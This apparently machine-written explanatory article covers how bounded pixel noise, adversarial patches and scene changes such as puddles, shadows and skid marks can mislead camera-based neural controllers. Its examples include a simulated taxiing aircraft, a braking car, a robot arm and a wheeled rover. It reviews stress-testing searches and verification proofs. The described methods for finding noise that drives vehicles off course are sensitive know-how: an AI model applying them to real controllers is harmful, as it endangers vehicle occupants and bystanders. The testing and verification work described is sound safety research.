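# Pixel noise and semantic change as threats to camera-based neural controllers

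## How does a neural controller steer from camera images?

A neural controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine. When the sensor is a camera, the network takes in an image as a grid of numbers and outputs a steering angle, a braking force, or a quantity that a simple formula converts into one of these. The network learns to do this from example images, without a written rule for telling a painted line from the asphalt, so nobody can look up in advance which images will mislead it.

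A small aircraft can taxi along the centreline of a runway by using a neural network to estimate its distance from the line from images taken by a camera on its right wing. Two kinds of change to these images can make the aircraft turn the wrong way. Adversarial noise consists of changes to pixel values, each kept within a set bound, that someone chooses in order to alter the network's output. For example, a faint pattern of lighter and darker pixels added to each image can make the network misjudge the distance. A semantic perturbation is a change in the image that comes from something in the scene. For example, when the sun is low, a puddle can reflect a bright patch of sky into the part of the image where the line should be.

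Some vehicles on public roads already steer using cameras. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the robotaxi service that Tesla launched in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, whose cars rely on cameras alone. Aircraft are less far along. Boeing (2025) tested automatic taxiing on a single-engine Cessna at a NASA facility in California, with the pilots largely hands off the controls. It attributes the steering to "sensors and advanced systems" and does not mention a camera network. Since 2020, researchers have studied a separate taxiing controller, a small network that steers a simulated Cessna.

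### The closed loop

The state of a vehicle is the short list of physical quantities that describe it at one moment. For the taxiing aircraft the list has two entries: the crosstrack position p, which is the distance from the centreline, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. The camera turns that state into an image, under whatever light and weather prevail. The controller C turns the image into an action, and the dynamics f give the next state from the present state and the action. One step is then

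s′ = f(s, C(camera(s, conditions)))

where s is the present state and s′ the next one. The new state determines the next image, the next image leads to the next action, and so on round. This cycle is the closed loop. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write the same equation with different letters.

Of the three functions, only the camera has no formula. The dynamics take a line or two of trigonometry, and the controller, though opaque, is a network whose weights are all known. The camera's second input, the conditions, includes more than the weather. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, count the aircraft's position along the runway among the conditions, because p and θ do not determine it. Two images from the same state can therefore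 differ, and one may show a dash of the centreline just ahead while the other shows the gap between two dashes.

How much a misread image matters also depends on the control loop. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, point out that a vision error may be harmless for a stationary robot and catastrophic for a fast drone. A wrong output for one image is a component fault, but whether the aircraft leaves the runway depends on the images that follow and how the network responds to them.

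### Estimating the state, or steering directly

Some networks only estimate the vehicle's state from the image, such as "2 metres off the line, pointing 5 degrees away from it", and a handwritten control law converts those two numbers into a steering angle. An end-to-end network maps camera images, sometimes with other inputs such as speed or a map, directly to steering and acceleration. Tesla's driving software became end-to-end in 2024 with version 12, which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, replaced the whole chain from camera input to vehicle actuation with one neural network.

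An estimator is easier to inspect than a network that outputs commands directly, because an engineer can compare its reported position with the true one. The difference can be slight for a mathematical analysis. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained the original taxiing network to estimate position and heading. Because the network's last layer and the control law that follows it are both linear, they merged the two into a network that takes an image and returns a rudder command, without changing the aircraft's behaviour.

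### The taxiing aircraft

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator with photo-realistic graphics. It taxis at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, and the wing camera supplies one image per second. The aircraft fails if it goes more than 10 m from the centreline.

Julian and colleagues used the rudder law r = 0.015p + 0.008θ. Later papers steer with an angle φ instead and move the aircraft by two equations, which Cai and colleagues give as

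p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

with φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p and θ are the network's estimates and not the true values. The speed v is 5 m/s, L is the 5 m between the front and back wheels, and Δt is 0.05 s. The position and heading thus change twenty times a second, while the steering angle changes only when a new image arrives and stays fixed in between.

Akinwande and colleagues list θ in radians for the dynamics, while Chakraborty and colleagues state it in degrees. Only degrees fit the steering law. An aircraft 10 m off the line and parallel to it gets φ = −7.4, which is a gentle turn in degrees but more than a full revolution in radians. The code repository of Katz, Corso and Strong, *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, confirms this, since the labels in the network's training data are in metres and degrees. The steering law therefore takes metres and degrees and returns degrees. The second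 update equation, however, gives a change in radians, which is multiplied by 57.3 before being added to a heading in degrees.

Suppose the aircraft is 2 m from the centreline, points 5° further away from it, and the network reads both numbers correctly. Then φ = −0.74 × 2 − 0.44 × 5 = −3.68°. In the next twentieth of a second the position grows by 5 × 0.05 × sin 5°, or 0.022 m, and the heading changes by 0.05 × tan(−3.68°) = −0.0032 radians, or −0.18°. The new state is 2.022 m and 4.82°. Twenty such steps pass before the next image. Carried on for three seconds, with a perfect reading each time, the same arithmetic gives:

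| Time | Position p | Heading error θ | Steering angle φ from the new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 m | 5.0° | −3.7° |
| 1 s | 2.28 m | 1.3° | −2.3° |
| 2 s | 2.30 m | −1.0° | −1.3° |
| 3 s | 2.17 m | −2.2° | −0.6° |

The aircraft drifts outwards for a little under two seconds, then turns back towards the line.

The same equations show how a misreading affects the aircraft's path. If the aircraft is on the centreline and the network places it 5 m to one side in a single image, the aircraft turns by 3.7° and moves about 15 cm before the next image corrects it. If the network makes the same error in every image, the aircraft settles where the *estimated* position is zero, which is 5 m from the centreline but still on the runway. To push it off the runway, a constant error would have to exceed 10 m in position or reach about 17° in heading. Real errors, however, change as the view changes,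 and someone who chooses the noise can change it for every image.

The small network in the running example, which Akinwande and colleagues call TinyTaxiNet, is different from TaxiNet, an experimental network supplied by Boeing. Both read images from a camera on the right wing and pass position and heading to a handwritten controller, but results for one do not carry over to the other. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) says that Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet is that the aircraft should stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. An aircraft 5 m off the line therefore passes the 10 m test but fails Boeing's.

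### From camera frame to 128 numbers

The small network never receives the full camera frame. A colour frame of 200 × 360 pixels holds 216,000 numbers, far more than the steering task needs, and a large input makes any later proof harder. Julian and colleagues shrink each frame in four steps:

1. Crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose.
2. Resize the rest to 128 × 256 pixels and convert it to greyscale.
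3. Divide it into 128 boxes of 16 × 16 pixels, and replace each box by the mean of its 16 brightest pixels.
4. Add the same amount to all 128 values, or subtract it, so that their average is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The resulting image is 8 × 16 pixels. The network that processes it is also tiny, with three hidden layers and a total of 32 ReLUs (units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero).

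The third step averages only the 16 brightest pixels in each box, which keeps thin painted lines visible. A line one pixel wide that crosses a box from top to bottom covers 16 of its 256 pixels. If the paint has brightness 0.9 and the asphalt 0.4, the average over the whole box is 0.43, barely brighter than bare asphalt, while the average of the 16 brightest pixels is 0.9. However, any other bright object of the same size has the same effect. A glint from a puddle needs to cover only a sixteenth of a box to set the box's value by itself, whereas a dark stain on bare asphalt has to cover nearly the whole box before it has much effect.

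The fourth step helps with changes in lighting. If the sun comes out and every value rises by 0.1, the shift subtracts 0.1 and the network's input stays the same. This works only for changes that are even across the image. If the puddle raises 8 of the 128 values by 0.4 each, the average rises by 0.025 and the shift subtracts 0.025 from every value, so the parts of the image that show dry runway become slightly darker.

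The controller works well on ordinary images. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations, 100 for each of four cloud conditions, from random starts up to 5 m off the centreline and up to 20° off course. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline and never more than about 1 m. The runs simulated times between 9 am and 3 pm, so they provide little evidence about performance with the sun near the horizon. Julian and colleagues also note that a real taxiway would add skid marks, reflective puddles and paint spots.

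### The braking car

A second system turns up often enough in this field to need an introduction. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and has to stop before reaching it. The state is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v, and the camera frames, 32 × 32 pixels in grey or colour, come from the driving simulator CARLA. One network estimates the distance from the frame. Another takes that estimate together with the true speed and returns a braking command u between 0 and 1, twenty times a second. With the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read out of the released model, each step is

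d ← d − vΔt

v ← v − (2.53 + 5.40u)Δt

with Δt again 0.05 s. Cai and colleagues introduced the benchmark, with distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s.

Some crashes in this system would happen even if the network read every camera image correctly. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², so a car moving at 20 m/s needs more than 25 m to stop and will hit an obstacle 20 m away. An analysis has to separate these starting states from those where a crash depends on how the network reads the image.

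### Bounds, searches and proofs

The size limit on adversarial noise is usually an L-infinity bound δ, the largest change allowed to any single pixel. With δ = 0.03, a pixel of value 0.50 can take any value from 0.47 to 0.53, and all 128 pixels of the taxiing image can change independently and at the same time. A network is locally robust at an image if no noise within δ changes its output by more than some tolerance ε. Software can prove or refute local robustness for a small network, but the result covers only one image and one output, and the aircraft will have moved by the time the camera takes the next image.

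A semantic perturbation has no such natural limit. A skid mark across the centreline may darken a few pixels from 0.9 to 0.3 and leave the others unchanged. The mark's physical length, darkness and position on the runway bound the perturbation instead.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as finding a sequence of disturbances, called a counterexample, that makes the system violate its specification. A sequence of noise that steers the aircraft past the 10 m mark in a simulated run is a counterexample, and Julian and colleagues found some. One counterexample proves that the system can fail in the simulator, but even a thousand runs without a failure don't prove that it can't, because the next run might fail. More sampling does increase confidence, as Corso and colleagues say, but it doesn't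 provide a proof.

Verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For example, it might prove that an aircraft starting anywhere within 5 m of the centreline and 5° of its direction never passes the 10 m mark, in any lighting condition on a given list. Stating the set is difficult. A program can work with "every image within δ of this one", which is precise, but not with "every image of a wet runway at sunset". Cai and colleagues find the same problem even with "all images with a car 5 metres ahead", so they replace the camera with a generative model, a network that produces images.

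Even with a precise set, a verifier can seldom compute exactly where the vehicle might go. The states it can be in after a given time, from a given set of starting states, form its reachable set, which usually has an awkward curved shape. The verifier encloses this set in a simpler shape, such as a box. The box is an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. If the true positions after one second lie between 2.2 and 2.4 m, a box from 2.0 to 2.7 m is adequate, because if the whole box is on the runway, the true positions are too. If the box reaches 10.3 m, past the runway's edge, the result is inconclusive, because the aircraft may be able to leave the runway or the box may just be too big.

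## What can a search over bounded pixel noise show, and what can it not?

Julian and colleagues looked for the most likely sequence of noisy images that would drive the taxiing aircraft off the runway. They add noise to the network's 128 input values, and the noise can differ from image to image. There are too many possible sequences to try them all. Even if each value could only rise or fall by δ, a single image would have 2¹²⁸ possible noise patterns, about 3 × 10³⁸, and one run down the runway uses dozens of images. Their method, adaptive stress testing, therefore splits the task in two. A verification program finds the noise that disturbs the steering most in a single image, and a learning algorithm chooses how strong that noise should be and which way it should push the steering for each image.

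### The worst noise for one image

The verification program is Marabou, which answers yes-or-no questions about small neural networks. Julian and colleagues ask it whether any noise within δ can raise the rudder command by at least ε:

|nᵢ| ≤ δ for every value i, and f(x + n) − f(x) ≥ ε

Here x is the image, n is the noise, and f is the network with the control law merged into its last layer. Marabou returns an example of such noise if any exists, and otherwise returns a proof that no pattern within δ qualifies.

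A single query does not give the largest possible change in rudder command, so the search narrows a range that contains it. The range runs from a value of ε for which Marabou has found noise that changes the command by that much to a higher value for which it has proved that no such noise exists. Each round runs ten queries in parallel at evenly spaced values within the range, which shrinks it to one eleventh of its width. The search stops once the width falls below 0.003 in rudder command, the change that a position error of 20 cm would cause under the paper's control law. The same procedure in the other direction gives the noise that lowers the command most.

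The learning algorithm sets the noise for each image by choosing one signed number instead of 128 numbers. A value of +0.035 stands for the pattern within 0.035 that raises the rudder command most, and −0.035 stands for the one that lowers it most.

### Choosing the sequence

Reinforcement learning normally trains a controller by rewarding good behaviour. In adaptive stress testing the controller stays fixed, while the learning algorithm controls the noise and does best when the aircraft fails. For each image it picks a noise level from a short list. Marabou computes the pattern, the network steers by the noisy image, and the simulator moves the aircraft on until the next one. The reward for that step is

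- 0 if the aircraft is now more than 10 m from the centreline,
- log p(a) if the run continues, where p(a) is the likelihood of the noise a,
- −α − β × (distance from failure) if the run ends without a failure, which happens 200 m down the runway.

The constants α and β are very large, so the algorithm must find a failure before it gains anything by looking for a likelier one. Julian and colleagues model the size of the noise with a normal distribution, p(a) = N(δ | 0, σ²), which makes small disturbances more likely than large ones. They treat successive images as independent, so the rewards of a run that ends in failure add up to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence.

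The published scores fit σ = 0.01, with each image adding −0.92 − δ²/(2σ²), or about −4.8 at δ = 0.028 and −8.9 at δ = 0.040. Because every extra image lowers the score, a short sequence with strong noise can outrank a long one with weaker noise. In the published results, 11 images at δ = 0.040 score −98, while 26 images at δ = 0.028 score −126.

These scores are not probabilities of failure in service. The likelihood depends only on the bound, so a pattern that Marabou has fitted to the image gets the same likelihood as random speckle of the same size. If a real camera's noise were independent across the 128 values, the chance that every value had the same sign as in a given pattern would be one in 3 × 10³⁸. Corso and colleagues treat finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks, and adaptive stress testing does only the first.

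Julian and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search starts from one state near the centreline and grows a tree in which each branch is a choice of noise level. When it moves through the tree, it takes the branch with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the average total reward so far after choosing noise a in state s, N(s) counts the visits to that state, and N(s, a) counts how often the search has chosen a there. The square root is large for branches that the search has rarely tried, so some of its effort always goes to them. At each new state a random continuation of the run gives a first estimate of Q. To save time, Julian and colleagues interpolated these estimates from a set of runs that they had computed beforehand.

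Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate Q for any state. Training uses the same range of starting states as the 400 ordinary simulations and produces a rule for choosing the noise in a simulation that begins in any of them. This training took 24 to 36 hours of computing, compared with one to six hours for the tree search.

### Seven brightness steps

The table gives the results of both algorithms. With two noise levels, an algorithm could choose only the maximum noise in one direction or the other. Longer lists of levels add weaker noise in between.

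| Algorithm | Noise levels | Largest δ | Images until failure | Average δ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 | 0.020 | none found | | |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.027 | none found | | |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.028 | 26 | 0.028 | −126 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.029 | 24 | 0.029 | −123 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.035 | 21 | 0.035 | −148 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.040 | 11 | 0.040 | −98 |
| Tree search | 3 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.030 | −216 |
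| Tree search | 4 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.031 | −214 |
| Tree search | 6 | 0.035 | 46 | 0.028 | −250 |
| Deep Q-learning | 2 | 0.035 | 28 | 0.035 | −197 |
| Deep Q-learning | 4 | 0.035 | 39 | 0.033 | −253 |
| Deep Q-learning | 6 | 0.035 | 27 | 0.032 | −167 |

The failures began at a noise bound between 0.027 and 0.028, or about 7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. At 0.020, the noise never moved the aircraft more than 5 m from the centreline. At 0.040, the simplest possible strategy, pushing left in every image, took the aircraft off the runway after 11 images.

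When the noise is bounded at 0.035, a constant push to the left is too weak to force the aircraft off the runway. The tree search found noise that does so by turning the aircraft first to the right, then sharply left across the centreline and off the far side. With six noise levels, the aircraft weaves across the centreline, a little wider each time, until it leaves the runway. Julian and colleagues call this weaving a non-obvious failure, and it would be hard to anticipate by looking at single images.

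In a comparison run at δ = 0.035, Julian and colleagues drew 5,000 random noise patterns for every image and used the one that moved the rudder command most. This took about as long as running Marabou, but the aircraft never went more than 5 m from the centreline. The reason may be that the effects of random changes mostly cancel. As a rough calculation, if all 128 values had the same influence on the rudder, the worst pattern would add up 128 changes of size δ, while the strongest of 5,000 random patterns would be equivalent to only about 24. At this noise level, 21 images are enough to make the controller fail, but a tester using only random noise would have passed it.

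### Edge lines and gaps

A list of noise patterns is of little use to an engineer, so Julian and colleagues translated the noisy 8 × 16 images back into full camera frames. Many different frames shrink to the same small image, so they started with the original frame and lightened or darkened its pixels until it shrank to the noisy image. In the resulting frames, the noise had darkened the painted lines along the runway's edges until they were hard to see. The network apparently uses those lines to estimate position.

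In the weaving run at 0.035, the aircraft crossed the centreline at the 14th and 15th images, in the gap between two painted dashes. The same amount of noise moved the rudder command much further there than it had before. To check whether the gap mattered, the researchers replayed the noise strategy from different starting points along the runway. The runs that crossed the line between dashes reached the edge, while the others stayed on the runway.

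The noise is of no practical interest in itself, but it exposed a physically meaningful weakness. When the camera sees a gap and the edge lines are faint, the network has little left to steer by. An engineer could try adding training images of gaps, or the second camera on the left wing that Julian and colleagues suggest. The weakness also suggests that worn edge paint might cause trouble, though the noise runs do not test that.

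### What an empty search leaves open

The tree search found no failure at δ = 0.027, but this does not prove that the aircraft tolerates all noise up to 0.027. The table compares what the search covered with what a proof would have to cover.

| | The search at δ = 0.027 | A proof |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in each image | the two patterns that move the rudder furthest | every pattern within 0.027 |
| Starting state | one, near the centreline | every state in a stated set |
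| Position relative to the dashes | one | every position |
| Sequences | those that the tree search tried | every sequence |
| Camera images | those that the simulator drew during these runs | every image that the aircraft could meet |

At 0.035, the tree search missed a better failure sequence that was available to it. With two noise levels, +0.035 and −0.035, it found a failure after 21 images with a score of −148. With six levels, it found a failure only after 46 images, with a score of −250, even though the six levels include the original two and so allowed the same 21-image sequence. If the search missed every failure at 0.027 in this way, the result would look the same as if the controller were safe.

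Such misses are unsurprising because there are so many possible sequences. At 5 m/s the aircraft covers 200 m in about 40 images. Two choices per image give 2⁴⁰ sequences, roughly a trillion, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take 35 years. Six choices per image give about 10³¹ sequences.

Even trying all of those sequences would not cover every command the noise can cause. The network's output changes continuously with its input, so noise within δ can produce any rudder command between the lowest and the highest, but the two-level search tries only those two. The most extreme command for each image is not necessarily the most dangerous over a whole run. The failure at 0.035 already depends on turning the "wrong" way first, and another might depend on a half-strength turn that brings the aircraft to a gap between dashes at the right moment.

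The starting point matters for the same reason. When Julian and colleagues moved it along the runway, the same noise strategy sometimes failed to push the aircraft off. The tree search used only one starting state, and a start a few metres further on might have given a threshold higher or lower than the 0.028 in the table. The deep Q-learning runs cover many starts, but all three used δ = 0.035, so they don't show what happens at 0.027.

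The 200 m limit also affects which failures the searches can find. In the two-level tree searches, failures take more images as the noise gets weaker, from 11 at 0.040 to 26 at 0.028. The searches would miss a failure at 0.027 that needs a longer runway.

More computing power would help with some of this, but not with the simulator. Marabou can analyze all noise patterns at once because it has the network's weights. Nobody has a comparable description of X-Plane, which can only produce one image at a time, for one position, hour of the day and kind of sky. Corso and colleagues call such a system a black box and point out that ruling out failures by sampling may take a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of samples.

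### What proofs about single images now reach

Marabou's answers about individual images are proofs, and programs that produce such proofs have improved considerably since 2020. A yearly competition tests them on the same questions with the same time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on each layer's output and, where these are too loose to decide the question, splits the problem into cases and tightens the bounds. Second place went to Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

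Many of the questions are about whether any noise within an L-infinity bound can change how a network classifies a picture. The largest network in this group has 138 million parameters, while the taxiing network has 32 ReLUs. For all 18 questions about the largest network, α,β-CROWN proved that the noise could not change the classification. Some of these questions allowed noise on a single pixel, and others on all 150,528 input values. For two networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 questions, with 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples. It also proved 66 of 72 properties of a small object detector.

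A verifier's success rate on a chosen list of questions does not show what share of ordinary pictures it can prove safe. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network in the report classifies 83.5% of the pictures correctly when trained to withstand noise of 2/255. α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of all pictures were both correctly classified and safe from such noise. At 8/255, or 0.031, which is close to the level at which the taxiing controller fails, the same type of network classifies 57.2% correctly, and the proofs cover 35.5%. These networks were specially trained to make proofs possible, and training them to tolerate stronger noise evidently lowers their ordinary accuracy considerably.

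The competition includes 45 questions about networks that recognise traffic signs and store most of their weights as +1 or −1. No program proved any of these networks robust around even one image, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the questions.

A reported proof may also be wrong. When two programs give conflicting results, the organisers require a working counterexample from the one reporting a violation, so a mistaken proof goes unnoticed if nobody finds one. On 200 problems about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the program ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN only 123. The designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose programs that report false proofs.

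### Why these proofs do not add up to a safe run

A proof for one image bounds the error in one command, but a proof for every possible image can sometimes bound the error over the whole run. Suppose someone proved that, for every image the camera could deliver anywhere on the runway, noise within δ never puts the network's position reading more than 3 m off, and that the heading reading is always right. With the steering law and equations of motion given earlier, an aircraft that starts on the centreline would then stay within about 3 m of it, however the noise varied from image to image. Proofs for a thousand test images would not guarantee this, because the reading could be 15 m off on the next image.

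The missing images may not resemble the tested ones. An engineer would normally take test images from ordinary taxiing, with the aircraft close to the line. Noise moves the aircraft to places where it does not normally go, and the weaving run shows that some of the views from there are much easier to disturb. Robustness results from the start of that run would have been correct but would have underestimated what the noise could do 14 images later.

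The tolerance ε is measured in rudder units, and someone has to analyze the closed loop to find out whether a change of that size is harmless. Julian and colleagues point out that robustness around single images cannot determine how much noise the controller can safely take.

*Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the size of the error is a poor guide. It examined networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. Wu, Guo and colleagues placed a patch of chosen pixels over about 5% of the picture in simulated camera images. Unlike noise with an L-infinity bound, the patch can change the pixels under it by any amount. While the patch stayed in view, the arm completed 9% of a set of long tasks, compared with 91% without it and 80% with a patch of random pixels.

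Wu and colleagues then removed the patch partway through each run and let the arm continue with clean images. After about two seconds of exposure to the patch, only 36.2% of runs could still be completed in the remaining time. They also disturbed the arm's commands directly, by the same amount at each step but in random directions, and 89.9% of those runs recovered. When the direction stayed constant throughout a run, 87.0% recovered. Errors of equal size had very different consequences, depending on where they had moved the arm. Single-image robustness only bounds the size of each error, so it would not have distinguished these runs.

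The arm failed by running out of time, and no object left the work area. Wu and colleagues also tried retraining the network to cope with the patch. The retrained version completed 47.4% of the long tasks it attempted when it took over after one block of commands, or 0.4 seconds, but only 20.5% when it took over after five blocks. These tests were all in simulation and used one family of patches that existed only as pixels in the image, so they do not show how a printed patch would affect a real robot.

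### A search that ends in a guarantee

Proofs about single inputs can be combined into a proof about a whole run when the controller chooses from a short list of actions, such as turning left, going straight or turning right, and the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. Noise can then affect the vehicle only by changing which action the network picks. From any state, the vehicle has only as many possible next states as it has actions, whereas the taxiing aircraft, with its continuous rudder, has infinitely many.

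A minimum-noise trajectory search uses a verifier to find, for each action, the smallest amount of noise that would make the network choose it. The action the network would take anyway needs no noise. The possible runs form a tree with a noise value on every branch, and the noise a run requires is the largest value along its path. The search always extends the path that requires the least noise so far, and it stops as soon as a path ends in a failure.

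In a simple example, a car can either keep straight or swerve, and it leaves its lane if it swerves twice within three steps. At the start, keeping straight needs no noise, and a swerve needs noise of 0.6% of the sensor's range. After one step straight ahead, a swerve needs 0.4%, and a second swerve after that needs 0.5%. The search first follows the noise-free path, where the car goes straight three times and stays in its lane. It then follows the path with the 0.4% swerve and finds the failure when the car swerves again at 0.5%. It never explores what follows a swerve in the first step, because any such run needs at least 0.6%.

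The theorem is that the failing run found this way requires the least noise of any failing run from that starting state within the chosen number of steps. The proof is by contradiction. If some other failing run required less noise, every branch along it would require less than the worst branch of the returned run. Because the search takes the branches requiring the least noise first, it would have reached the end of the other run and stopped before taking that worst branch.

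In the example, noise below 0.5% therefore cannot make the car leave its lane. The empty search at δ = 0.027 could not support this kind of statement. If the search that produces the 0.5% bound stops early, the noise level it has reached is still a proven lower bound, because it has checked every path below that level and found them all safe.

The guarantee holds for only one starting state, and sampling many starting states leaves those in between unchecked. Its precision also depends on how precisely the verifier finds each noise figure. The tree grows quickly, with five actions over 15 steps giving 30 billion paths. The search skips many of them, but it is practical only if few enough remain to visit. Researchers have used the method on networks with a handful of numerical inputs, such as the positions and headings of two aircraft, and not on camera images. A simulator could in principle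 supply an image for each state in the tree, but the guarantee would then cover only those images.

The taxiing controller does not meet the theorem's conditions, because its rudder can take any position. Restricting the rudder to, say, five positions would meet them but would also produce a different controller, and a noise sequence that makes one controller fail may not make the other fail.

### From a simulated rover to a real one

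Testing is still the usual approach for controllers that steer continuously from camera images, and almost all of it takes place in simulators. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) checked how well failures found in simulation carry over to a real robot. They used a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a track between lines of coloured tape. A neural network sets its speed and turning rate from the image from its front camera. They added up to ten small discs of random noise at fixed places in the image, covering less than a tenth of it in total.

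The search looks for disc positions that greatly change the turning rate while altering few pixels. It scores each candidate on individual images, as a robustness check would, and the candidates are then run in a simulator to see whether the rover leaves the track. When the search used one image at a time, a median of half the patterns it kept caused a failure across repeated searches. The median rose to 70% when it used 51 representative images and concentrated on the regions that influence the network most. Even then, the remaining patterns strongly disturbed the network's output without driving the rover off the track.

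Sohail and colleagues then took 60 patterns to the real rover, 30 that had caused a failure in simulation and 30 that had not. They ran each pattern twice in the simulator and once on the robot, and compared every simulated run with the real one:

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on it | 28 | 31 |

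Failures in simulation reliably predicted failures on the robot, where 58 of 61 recurred. Patterns that failed early in the simulator also tended to fail early on the real track. Safe runs in simulation predicted safety much less reliably, since in 28 of 59 cases the same pattern drove the real rover off its track. Sohail and colleagues conclude that a simulation without failures does not prove safety.

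These figures come from one robot and one network. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which leave a disturbed rover less room to recover. Some of the 28 misses may be due to this difference in tracks rather than to how the simulator draws images or models the wheels, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

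## Why do limits on pixel noise leave out shadows, skid marks and weather?

A noise bound allows only a small change to each pixel, so it leaves out puddles, shadows and skid marks, which change some pixels by a large amount in a pattern that depends on the scene.

### A puddle measured as noise

As an illustration with invented values, suppose a wet patch reflects the sky and brightens 6 of the taxiing network's 128 values from 0.4 to 0.9. The average of the image rises by 6 × 0.5 / 128 = 0.023, so the last step of the image preparation subtracts 0.023 from every value. The six bright values end up about 0.477 higher than they would on a dry runway, and the other 122 about 0.023 lower.

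The table compares this change with the largest possible noise at δ = 0.028, the level at which Julian and colleagues' noise search first succeeded.

| Measure of size | Puddle | Noise at δ = 0.028 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to one value (L-infinity) | 0.477 | 0.028 | 17 |
| Euclidean distance (root of the summed squares) | 1.20 | at most 0.32 | 3.8 |
| Sum of all the changes | 5.72 | at most 3.58 | 1.6 |

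A proof that covers noise up to 0.028 does not cover the puddle, because the distances are larger than that. The distances do not measure how much the puddle would disturb the steering, since it might lie in a part of the image that hardly affects the network's output.

Widening the bound to 0.477 would include the puddle, but also many images that no runway produces. A value of 0.5 could then become anything from 0.02 to 0.98. If paint has a value of 0.9 and asphalt 0.4, the centreline could fade almost to asphalt while a new line appeared several metres to one side. That image has a different correct position reading, so a network that gave the same reading for every image in the set would have to be ignoring the line. Even a bound of 0.25 is too wide, because it includes an image in which paint and asphalt are both 0.65 and the line disappears.

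Changing the measure does not solve the problem. A Euclidean bound of 1.20 includes the puddle, but it also allows noise of 0.106 in all 128 values at once. A limit of 5.72 on the sum of the changes allows noise of 0.045 in all of them. Noise of 0.040 was enough to drive the simulated aircraft off the runway in 11 images, so neither bound could be used to prove safety from that starting state, even if every puddle were harmless.

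Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a large enough noise bound may contain the images produced by shadows and changes of viewpoint, but it ignores the constraints on how their pixels change together. The resulting bounds on the network's output are too loose to prove anything.

A puddle can change an image only in limited ways. Four numbers might describe a simple puddle: its position along the runway, its position across it, its size and its brightness. As these vary, the images form a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, whereas a noise bound fills a small box in all 128 dimensions. The surface soon extends outside the box, so the bound leaves out some puddle images. Most of the box also consists of images that these puddles can't produce. For example, no puddle alternately raises and lowers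 neighbouring values by 0.028 across the whole image.

A proof that covers every puddle and a proof that covers pixel noise apply to different sets of images, which overlap only where a change in the scene is very faint. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) verified the taxiing controller over realistic runway images and left combining such images with noise to future work.

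### What the image preparation removes

Re-centring the average on 0.5 cancels an even change in brightness, provided that no pixel has reached the top of its scale, but a change of contrast survives. Multiplying every pixel by a factor k turns a prepared value x into

0.5 + k(x − 0.5)

so every value moves closer to 0.5 when k is below 1. Suppose that 10 of the 128 values show paint and the rest show asphalt. With the brightnesses used above, the prepared values are 0.96 for paint and 0.46 for asphalt. Halving the contrast changes them to 0.73 and 0.48. The paint has moved by 0.23, or eight times the noise level of 0.028. Only a loss of contrast of up to about 6% stays within that level.

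This matters for daylight as well as fog. In a camera whose pixel values are proportional to the light it receives, halving the light halves every value, unless the camera adjusts its exposure. Re-centring corrects only part of this change, because it is a multiplication. The preparation could also rescale each image to a fixed contrast, but this would amplify sensor noise. In an image with half the usual contrast, noise of 0.028 would become 0.056.

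A shadow darkens only part of the image, but re-centring spreads its effect to the rest. If a hangar's shadow covers a quarter of the image and lowers the 32 values there from 0.4 to 0.2, the average falls by 0.05. After re-centring, the shaded values are 0.15 lower and the sunlit ones are 0.05 higher, so even the sunlit values have changed by nearly twice 0.028.

A skid mark matters only where it covers some of a box's 16 brightest pixels. In the earlier example of a box crossed by a line one pixel wide, the paint supplies all 16:

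- A mark beside the line has no effect on the box's value, however dark it is.
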